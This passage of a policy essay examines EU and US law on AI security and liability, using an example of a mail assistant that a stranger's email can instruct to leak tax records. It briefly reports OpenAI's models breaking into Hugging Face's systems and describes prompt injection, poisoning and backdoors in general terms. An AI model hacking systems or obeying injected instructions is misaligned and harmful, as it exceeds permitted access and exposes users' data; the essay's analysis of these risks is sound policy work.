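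MITRE opposes a single AI agency and would leave enforcement to regulators that already know their industries, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical software. This works well for a hospital's diagnostic tool, but no comparable agency examines office software before sale, so a general mail assistant could reach buyers without a security review.

### Article 15 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in turning this approach into law. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its main pre-market requirements for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. The provider, which for most products is the integrator, must meet the requirements before putting the system on the market. For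 most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own product, and only some biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and monitoring the system in use.

The security requirements are in Article 15. Its first paragraph, as given on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's lifecycle. The duty therefore continues after the sale, which matters when the provider keeps retraining the system.

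Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. It mentions accuracy and robustness but not cybersecurity. Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the Act, the instructions must also give the level of robustness and cybersecurity at which the provider tested the system. This should help buyers who cannot assess security themselves, but without an agreed measure, two providers' statements may not be comparable.

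Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backups. If a system keeps learning after sale, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into it as new inputs.

Under paragraph 5, high-risk systems "shall be resilient" against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Read literally, this is stricter than the duty concerning errors, which only requires systems to be as resilient "as possible". No developer can make a model fully resilient, but the next sentence makes the duty achievable by requiring only solutions that are appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

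The paragraph then lists the attacks that providers must deal with "where appropriate". Against data poisoning, a provider might check where its training data came from and look for suspicious examples. The list also includes model poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a ready-made component used in training. This could cover a backdoor in a model that an integrator downloads and adapts. The other items are adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". Confidentiality attacks would cover attempts to extract training data, but the Article does not explain "model flaws".

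The provider must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" all of these attacks. This wording is sensible because a provider that cannot prevent prompt injection can still limit the damage, as David C recommends.

Article 15 uses the word "appropriate" without specifying how skilled the testers must be or how many attacks may succeed. Suppose one provider of a hiring tool tries 100 published attacks and 2 succeed. Another hires a team that studies its defences and designs 100 adaptive attacks against them, and 30 succeed. The second provider's product may well be safer despite its worse score.

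The legislators left these matters to harmonised standards, as is usual in EU product law. One article has to cover medical devices, hiring tools and systems that assess creditworthiness, so it could hardly contain a test procedure for each. However, this approach works only once the standards exist.

### Robustness and AI agents

Researchers use the word "robustness" more broadly than Article 15 appears to. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks, from natural robustness, which often concerns inputs that differ from the training data without anyone having tampered with them. Article 15 seems to put unintentional errors under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity, but it defines neither term.

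A cybersecurity problem and a robustness problem may be impossible to tell apart from the outside. Suppose a car's camera misreads a stop sign because of a sticker on it. This is a cybersecurity problem if a saboteur chose the sticker to fool the camera, but a robustness problem if a teenager put it there to advertise a band. The classification has legal consequences because a provider can sometimes meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with a different EU law, while the robustness requirement still applies in full.

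Article 15's list of attacks also fits AI agents poorly. Its examples concern training data, model components and inputs that cause a "mistake". Following a stranger's instructions is arguably a mistake, and the general duty to resist unauthorised third parties covers it anyway. But the damage comes from what the product then allows the model to do, and the list doesn't mention tools, permissions or keeping untrusted text away from them. A provider could address every attack on the list and still give its agent far too much access.

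It is also unclear whether a user can be an "unauthorised third party". The stranger who writes to the bookkeeper clearly is one, but a bookkeeper who talks the assistant into drafting a fraudulent letter has permission to use it, even if not for fraud.

### Duties for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including the large language models on which integrators build their products. Under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

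These duties are less relevant to the mail assistant than they sound. The adversarial testing is meant to find and reduce systemic risks, which means harm on a very large scale. A leak of one accounting firm's tax records would not qualify, although a weakness that exposed thousands of firms at once might. The cybersecurity duty mainly protects the model against theft and tampering, so a developer could guard the model's parameters perfectly and still sell access to a model that follows instructions in strangers' emails.

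The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Commission says its AI Office held technical dialogues with developers during that year about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Most of the relevant developers signed a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories.

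Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, 2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than thirty recipients received requests, some about the safety of advanced models and others about copyright and transparency. These requests show that the office is using its powers, but they come well before any finding that a developer broke the law.

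Companies that build on a general-purpose model also have a channel for reporting a developer whose cybersecurity falls short, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Their reports could be useful because they are likely to notice problems in a model that a small office in Brussels would miss, but they may hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

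### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers far more products. Adopted in October 2024, it applies to "products with digital elements", meaning most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, whether or not the product is high-risk or contains a model. As adopted, its product requirements apply from 11 December 2027, and a duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities began in September 2026.

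A manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks and design it accordingly. Among other things, it must sell the product with secure default settings, protect the confidentiality of data, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and reduce the impact of incidents. After the sale it must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will probably use the product for less time. This could be hard to do for a product built on a rented model, since the developer may withdraw the model long before the five years are over. The integrator would then have to move the product to a new model and check its security again.

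The manufacturer must also sell the product "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". This rule is reasonable for ordinary software, but applied literally to language models it could ban every assistant that reads outside text. However, the Act calls a vulnerability exploitable if an adversary could effectively use it under practical operating conditions, so an integrator could arguably comply by limiting what an attacker can do with the weakness. For example, if the assistant cannot send anything while it reads strangers' mail, a stranger can still confuse the model but cannot steal files that way. Courts and regulators have not yet said whether they accept this reading.

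Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets the Act's essential requirements also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity shows the level of protection Article 15 requires. Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply. In 2026 the legislators copied the Article 12 rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find.

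The overlap saves companies from proving the same thing twice, but a manufacturer with a good checklist for ordinary software may treat the model as one more component. To prevent this, the Cyber Resilience Act's recitals direct manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessments. Self-assessment of cybersecurity under the AI Act is not enough for some sensitive products, which the Cyber Resilience Act calls "important" or "critical". These products must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's own assessment procedures, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024).

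### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The original AI Act would have applied it to the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the supporting standards by the end of April 2025. They missed that deadline, and the work continued into 2026. Providers therefore faced a duty to reach an "appropriate" level of security without the standards needed to define it.

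National governments were also late. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline had been August 2025. A provider in another country might not have known which authority would supervise it.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready, with a final date by which they would apply regardless. The legislators chose fixed dates instead. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delays the rules by sixteen months for the uses in Annex III, to 2 December 2027, and by twelve months for AI in regulated products, to 2 August 2028. Reports give different dates for the Regulation's adoption because Parliament voted on 16 June 2026, the Council followed on 29 June, and the Official Journal uses the date of signature,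 8 July. The Regulation appeared in the Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the rules for Annex III would have started to apply.

According to the recitals to the Regulation, the rules were postponed because the standards were late and national authorities were not yet in place. The recitals also state that the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time". But the new dates no longer depend on the standards, so if the standards are late again, either providers will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the rules a second time.

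The Regulation also clarifies an exemption for existing products that could matter more than the delay. A high-risk system that is on the market before the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same model, as long as one copy was lawfully on sale before the deadline. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers without meeting Article 15, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 would have to comply. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

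This exemption fits badly with the argument that security has to come first because flaws are hard to remove later. It also gives companies a reason not to redesign their products, because an integrator that rebuilt its tool to limit the damage from prompt injection might trigger all of the high-risk duties. Still, products built on language models change often, and replacing the model may well count as a significant change, so the exemption may not last long for many of them.

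The postponement has also disappointed people who think the AI Act demands too much. Raposo, who has long criticised the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as excessive, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She is right about Article 15, since legislators changed its starting date but not its wording.

### Whether the mail assistant is high-risk

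The mail assistant is probably not high-risk, so Article 15 would not apply to it even after December 2027. Annex III covers certain uses of AI in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Summarising a bookkeeper's mail is not on the list, even if the assistant can open sensitive files. The assistant is also not a safety component of a regulated product. Regulation 2026/1744 now expressly excludes systems used only for assistance, convenience or efficiency from that category, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

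The recruiter's system in David C's example scores CVs, which the AI Act classes as an employment use, so its provider would have to protect it against a candidate who hides instructions in an application. The mail assistant might run on the same model and be vulnerable to the same attack. The Act treats the two differently because it classifies systems by their intended use, though the risk of the assistant leaking tax records depends more directly on what it can read and where it can send data.

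Classification by use also produces odd results for face recognition. A camera that searches a crowd for people on a list is high-risk, if it is legal. But the biometrics category excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be. A face check like ID.me's would probably fall outside that category, even if fraudsters often try to fool it.

The accounting firm could make the mail assistant high-risk by accident. If it used the assistant to rank job applicants, and so changed the purpose for which the integrator had sold it, the firm could legally become the provider. It would then owe duties under Article 15 that a small firm has no means of meeting. The integrator would normally have to help by supplying technical documentation, access for testing and information about known failures. However, Regulation 2026/1744 releases the integrator from this duty if it has clearly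 specified that customers may not turn the product into a high-risk system, which it could do with one sentence in the terms of sale.

The Cyber Resilience Act is therefore likely to do more for the firm's clients than the AI Act. An assistant sold as an add-in that customers install in their mail program is a product with digital elements, so from December 2027 the integrator would have to limit the ways an attacker can reach the client files, reduce the damage from a successful attack, and keep supplying security updates. But the Act generally does not cover a service that customers use only through a web browser. An integrator that offered the same assistant through a browser might have to meet neither Article 15 nor the Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements, even though an attack through the stranger's email would be just as effective.

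## The case for making someone pay for the harm

An integrator that sells its assistant through a browser may escape the EU's pre-market duties, but it would still have a reason to secure the product if it had to compensate the clients whose tax records leaked. People who favour liability want to use that incentive. The legislature would not have to choose a defence for every product, because the company would bear the loss and decide how to avoid it.

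Supporters of liability argue mainly that companies know their own systems better than regulators do. The integrator knows which tools its assistant can use, which attacks its testers have tried and how much each restriction would cost in lost sales. It can also change its defences within days of a new attack, while a regulator would still be collecting information. Voluntary standards also let the integrator choose its own defences, but give it little reason to improve them. According to *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (2025), NIST, Microsoft and others have published secure coding standards that could prevent many flaws, but firms often deliberately ignore them to cut costs and reach the market sooner.

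The case for liability depends on how easily a client can win, because an integrator has less motive to prevent leaks if it is unlikely to have to pay for them. In the illustrative figures used earlier, leaks cost an average of $50 per firm each year and the restriction that prevents them costs $20. An integrator that expected to pay for every leak would add the restriction. But if victims recover less than 40% of their losses, the integrator expects to pay less than $20 and saves money by leaving the restriction out.

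### Liability in place of detailed rules

Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, propose liability as the key mechanism for regulating AI. They argue that the EU's AI Act works backwards from a vast range of possible harms to their causes, and that this produces duties nobody can meet. For example, the Commission's draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete". A developer could check this only if it already had complete data about the world. (The final Act asks for such data only "to the best extent possible".)

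One proposal would replace the high-risk category with a simpler obligation for systems that companies keep updating. The developer and the company behind the product would jointly have to correct unlawful outcomes quickly, and the developer could not pass this duty on by contract. The two would also share liability for adversarial attacks on such systems. To comply, firms would need to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them.

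A duty to correct works well for a chatbot that keeps repeating a libel, but less well for prompt injection, because retraining does not remove the weakness and nobody can recall a stolen tax record. The integrator can still pay compensation for a leak, even if it cannot repair the model. Kretschmer and colleagues also recognise that heavy liability for developers could favour large firms, which can bear the legal risk more easily, and could steer development towards uses for which developers are rarely liable.

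### Suing the integrator for negligence in the United States

Suppose a criminal uses the stolen records to file a false tax return in a client's name, and she loses $5,000. To win a negligence claim, she must show that the integrator owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused a loss that the law compensates. US courts have decided few cases about attacks on machine learning, so her lawyer would have to argue from older cases.

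She bought nothing from the integrator, but she may still have a claim against it. Since *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), American courts have accepted that a manufacturer can owe a duty to people it has no contract with. That case concerned a physical injury, and courts have been more cautious about stolen data. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), thieves had taken the records of about 62,000 current and former employees of a hospital group and used some of the records to file false tax returns. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the group had a duty to take reasonable care of the data it had collected. This would help the client against the accounting firm, which collected her records. The integrator only supplied the tool that read them, so she would have to persuade the court to extend the duty to a company that did not collect the data.

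Breach is difficult to prove because the industry has no agreed standard of care. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) discuss a consumer drone that crashes because an adversarial example fools its image recognition, and point out that a court would have no established practice against which to judge the manufacturer. However, a court can find a company negligent even if its competitors behave the same way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tugboat owner had not given its boats working radios, which would have warned them of a storm. Few tugboat owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

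The judge in that case, Learned Hand, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. In the illustrative figures, B is $20 and P × L is $50, so omitting the restriction is negligent. The formula includes the clients' losses as well as the accounting firm's, but it depends on the same unmeasured probability as the FTC's unfairness test.

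To prove causation, the client must show that her records came from the assistant and not from her bank, her doctor or some other breach. She must also show which part of the product failed. Siva Kumar and colleagues give the example of a drone maker that takes a model from academic researchers, converts it to different software and runs it on a commercial cloud service. They recommend that engineers design systems to support investigations and keep appropriate logs. An integrator that keeps no logs may therefore be harder to sue.

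The other problem is that a criminal intervened. A later crime can relieve a careless defendant of liability, but generally not when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The integrator should restrict its assistant because strangers may send it hostile messages, so it would be odd to excuse the integrator because a stranger sent one. In *Dittman*, the court did not accept that the thieves' crime relieved the hospital group of its duty.

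### Financial losses, disclaimers and the meaning of "product"

Even if the client proves all this, she may lose under the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial losses when the defendant did not injure the plaintiff or damage her property. The rule prevents one careless act from creating liability to an unlimited number of people, and it lets parties allocate commercial risks by contract. The Pennsylvania court allowed the claim in *Dittman* because the duty to protect the data existed independently of any contract. Courts in other states have used the rule to reject claims about stolen data, so the client's prospects depend partly on where she lives. Musser and colleagues list the rule as one reason courts so rarely decide such cases.

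The accounting firm has a contract with the integrator, but it probably favours the integrator. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, explains that sellers offer software "as-is" and disclaim liability in long terms that customers cannot negotiate. Manufacturers of physical goods used similar disclaimers until courts refused to enforce them as strict liability developed in the twentieth century. Software companies can still use them. The integrator's terms do not bind the client, who never agreed to them.

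These doctrines can protect sellers of ordinary software well. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a file transfer program sold by Progress Software, and the attacks affected more than 40 million people. Dark Reading's *Software Security* reported that Progress had so far avoided liability for its customers' losses, although it faced a class action for negligence and breach of contract.

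Strict product liability would spare the client from proving carelessness, but it applies only to products, which courts have traditionally treated as tangible. A federal court in Florida addressed this question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother had sued the maker of Character.AI, a chatbot app, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The judge allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas or expression in its conversations. The ruling came at an early stage, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed it. Kahn (2026) reported in October, in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy, so even a successful claim against an AI company may still go unpaid.

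Other families have brought product liability claims against OpenAI, beginning with *Raine v. OpenAI* in August 2025. That December, a woman's estate sued the company over her son's conversations with ChatGPT, alleging harm after he had killed her. She was not the user, so the case raises the question of what a developer owes to people who don't use its product. But all of these suits concern death or injury, and none involves an attacker who manipulated the product.

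The distinction between bad design and bad content would help the client, because her complaint is about the assistant's permissions, not what it said. But even if she won the argument about products, a purely financial loss could defeat this claim too, because strict product liability generally covers injury to people and damage to property. Someone injured by a drone that had been fooled would have a much better case.

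### Cars that nobody had hacked

The accounting firm might want to sue before anything leaks, arguing that it paid for a secure assistant and received an insecure one. Car owners have brought similar claims in federal courts, which hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury.

In *Cahen v. Toyota*, car owners sued Toyota, Ford and General Motors in 2015, arguing that hackers could take control of their cars because the onboard computers lacked basic protection. Nobody had hacked the owners' cars, and the owners knew of no hack outside a controlled setting. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2015, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2017. The courts considered the risk of a future attack too speculative to count as an injury. The owners also said they had overpaid, but they had not shown that the alleged flaw had reduced their cars' market value.

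The owners who sued in *Flynn v. FCA* began with better evidence, because in July 2015 two researchers had remotely taken control of a Jeep on a highway while a journalist was driving it. Its maker, FCA, recalled 1.4 million vehicles to update their software. The owners sued FCA and the supplier of the entertainment system. The trial court rejected the claims based on fear of a future attack but let the owners argue that they had overpaid. It later dismissed the case because they had not produced evidence of overpayment when the companies challenged them to do so, and a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

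Under *Flynn*, a buyer may therefore still be able to sue if they can prove that a flaw makes a product worth less. That would be hard to prove for a mail assistant if every competing product has the same weakness, since the price may already reflect it. The courts have good reason to be cautious, because nearly all software contains undiscovered flaws, and every customer could sue if each flaw counted as an injury. But their caution means that an American damages claim will rarely make a company secure its product before someone gets hurt.

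### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has removed several of these obstacles by revising its 1985 law on defective products. The revised law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The Directive treats software as a product, including, according to the recitals in the Council of the European Union's text, AI systems and software used over the cloud. The mail assistant would therefore still be covered if it were sold through a browser, whereas the Cyber Resilience Act's product rules might not cover it. A company that puts its name on someone else's product counts as its manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, which could be a model, can also be liable. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such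 software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable use, its ability to keep learning, and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. The recitals state that a cybersecurity vulnerability can make a product defective, and that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A warning about prompt injection in the manual would therefore not make a defective product safe, though it might help an integrator defend against a charge of deception in the United States.

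Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software under its control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer that can still supply updates counts as having control. The Directive does not itself require anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that fails to issue a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm. If the user negligently fails to install an available update, a court may reduce or refuse that user's compensation.

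The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in normal use.

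Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and say that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to show that she faces these difficulties. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

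Under the Directive, if a product is defective, the manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced because a third party helped cause the damage. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer also cannot exclude or limit this liability by contract. An integrator would therefore be unable to use two of the arguments that would help it most in an American court, that a criminal caused the harm and that the customer accepted the product as it was.

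### The development-risk defence

A manufacturer can still avoid liability if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under its control. The test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, so an integrator cannot use this defence just because its own engineers had never heard of prompt injection, which researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. The lack of a complete repair does not help the integrator either, because the defence covers only defects that nobody could have discovered.

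A hidden backdoor is a harder case because experts know that attackers can poison training data, but perhaps no available test could have found the backdoor in a particular model. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered a similar argument under the old directive in 1995, after a reused mineral water bottle burst and injured a child. Bottlers knew that such bottles could have hairline cracks, and the court did not allow the defence merely because the bottler could not detect every crack. On that reasoning, a maker that knew about backdoors in general could not use the defence just because nobody could have found this one. Courts may decide otherwise for software, since a crack affects a single bottle but a backdoor is in every copy of the model.

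National laws can also differ on this defence. According to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of the member states by the law firm Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, and Germany will keep it except for genetic engineering products. Less than four months before the 9 December deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the Directive into national law. Twelve countries had drafts, and five had made no known public progress. People generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company until their government has passed the necessary law.

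### Losses the Directive leaves out

Despite these changes, the client with the stolen tax records probably could not recover under the Directive. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Its recitals distinguish the destruction of data from a leak, and state that neither purely economic loss nor infringement of privacy is enough by itself. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court was more generous on this point. The client might have a claim under the Directive if the leak made her ill, but she would need medical evidence.

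The result would be little better if the stranger told the assistant to delete the records. The Directive excludes data used for professional purposes, such as an accounting firm's files, even if someone also uses the data privately. The firm cannot claim for itself either, because only natural persons have a right to compensation. By contrast, a person whose home assistant deleted her family photographs could claim the cost of restoring them, and someone hurt by a car that misread an altered road sign could claim for the injury.

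ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that handle money. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people, but not for lost money. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan makes customers bear losses from an AI agent. The Directive would not have helped the American car owners much either, because it excludes damage to the defective product itself.

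The client's better route in Europe is data protection law, which the Directive leaves unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm when an organisation violates it. In 2023, after a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency exposed millions of people's data, the EU's Court of Justice held that fear of misuse can count as harm, that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate, and that an attack by criminals did not automatically excuse it. However, such a claim falls mainly on the organisation that decides how to use the data, which here is the small accounting firm. The firm can restrict which folders the assistant may open but cannot redesign the assistant.

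### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of these gaps. It would have kept national negligence law but made it easier to use. As Kretschmer and colleagues describe the proposal, a person who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her could have demanded evidence from its provider, and courts would have presumed a link between the provider's fault and the system's harmful output. Because it built on national law, the directive could have reached losses that the Product Liability Directive excludes. But the right to evidence applied only to high-risk systems, and the mail assistant is probably not one, so the directive would have been of limited help to the accounting firm's client.

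The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament argued on 22 October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the changes to the AI Act, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had also said the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. This answer does not help the client, because the AI Act sets duties and fines but gives injured people no general right to compensation, and its security requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

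### Bills in the US Congress

The American debate has moved quickly since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Most of it concerns AI systems that attack others rather than products that an attacker has fooled. In *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, Kovacs (2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question.

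Graham (2026) reported on 1 October, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, had introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill would do little for the accounting firm's client unless a court decided that an assistant sending her records to a stranger counts as hacking.

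The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, looks more relevant. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The client is a third party, although the integrator is a better defendant for her. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes the text as draft legislation. The AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin from September 2025, would have settled the question in *Garcia* by treating AI systems as products under federal law.

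Senate negotiators were also working on a broader draft in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. It could help or hurt victims, depending on how much state law it overrides. Negligence and product liability are mostly state law, so broad wording could remove existing claims along with the new state rules.

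Strict liability has gained support beyond Congress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc. Kahn compares strict liability to the rule for tiger owners, who must pay for injuries their tigers cause even if they took precautions. He warns that strict liability might not work, could restrict open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for its customers' mistakes may well prefer to run the service itself.

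### Whether a flaw in every model is a defect

A company could accept every rule described so far and still argue that prompt injection is not a defect, because every language model has the same weakness. Siva Kumar and colleagues raise this problem for the drone. They cite research arguing that adversarial examples will exist as long as a model makes any errors, and they ask whether a manufacturer that used the best available model was negligent.

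American product law gives this argument some force. In many states, a person who claims that a design is defective must show that the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer one, and no known language model is immune to prompt injection. The law also recognises that some useful products are unavoidably unsafe. The standard example is an early rabies vaccine, which could cause serious harm but protected people from a fatal disease. A seller was not liable if it prepared the vaccine properly and gave adequate warnings.

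The argument works better for the developer than for the integrator. The integrator sold a mail assistant, and could have made it safer with the same model by restricting its tools. Likewise, a drone maker might be unable to buy a perfect image classifier but able to add a second sensor that stops the drone before it hits someone. If the client can show that such a design was affordable, it does not matter that every model can be fooled.

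Some products may have no safer version. An agent that reads strangers' web pages and acts on what it finds could lose most of its value if its maker removed either ability. A plaintiff would then have to argue that the company should not have sold it at all. American courts rarely accept this argument. An influential summary of product law leaves open the possibility when a product's danger clearly outweighs its value, as with a toy gun that fires hard pellets, but useful office software would rarely meet that test.

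Musser and colleagues point out that companies can reasonably anticipate weaknesses common to all machine learning models. An integrator that knows any stranger can instruct its assistant, and still gives the assistant access to client files, has made a choice that a court can judge. Knowing about the flaw makes it hard to describe a resulting leak as bad luck, but it does not automatically make the sale negligent, since the integrator may have limited the damage well.

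European courts would ask what safety the public at large is entitled to expect. An integrator might argue that by 2026 everyone knows assistants can be fooled, so nobody is entitled to expect one that can't be. That argument is weak if publicity about a danger works no better than a warning in the manual, but the Directive is too new for any court to have ruled on it.

### Dempsey's floor and safe harbour

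Companies would still want to know in advance what they could be liable for. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveys 123 articles on liability for insecure software, and its first questions for lawmakers are about what should create liability. Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* finds that warranty, negligence, product liability and certification all lead to the question "How buggy is too buggy?"

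He proposes legislation with two parts. The first is a minimum standard that names specific flaws no product should contain, based on a list of common software weaknesses that MITRE maintains under a government contract. Like a building code, the standard would apply to the finished product. Existing frameworks for secure software mostly describe how developers should work, and he considers them too vague to serve as a basis for liability.

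The second part covers flaws above the floor, which may be subtle or hard to find. A company could be liable for these too, but a safe harbour would limit its liability if it had followed good development practices. *Standards for Software Liability* aims to reduce the cost of litigation and to answer the criticism that software security depends too much on context for a general rule.

The proposal suits ordinary software well, because a developer can usually remove a known type of flaw, but it suits machine learning less well. MITRE's list now includes prompt injection, and if the floor banned everything on the list, no company could lawfully sell a mail assistant. A workable floor would have to set rules for the product around the model, such as prohibiting an assistant from sending private files on the instructions of an unknown sender.

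The safe harbour also shifts losses to the client. If the integrator follows every recommended practice and a stranger still steals the records, the integrator has a defence and the client gets little or nothing. That may be fair to the integrator, and it gives other companies a clear reason to follow the practices too. But it weakens the main argument for liability, because once following the practices protects a company from lawsuits, the company has less reason to use what it knows about its own product to go beyond them.

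## The case for making flaws visible first

The FTC's unfairness test and Learned Hand's formula both depend on the probability that a product will leak, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it. An insurer that wants to sell the accounting firm cover against a $50,000 leak has the same problem. If the chance of a leak is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $5, but if it is 1 in 100, the loss is $500. An insurer with no record of past leaks can't tell which figure is closer, so it has to charge for the worst case or leave AI out of the policy.

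Some people therefore want lawmakers to start by collecting the missing information. They would require companies to accept and publish reports of flaws and to tell the authorities about successful attacks, and they would protect outsiders who look for weaknesses. A legislature can do this without deciding how secure a product must be, so it may find these measures easier to agree on than a pre-market requirement. Companies have little reason to volunteer the information, because an integrator that announces a leak may lose customers to a competitor that didn't disclose its own.

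### How disclosure works for ordinary software

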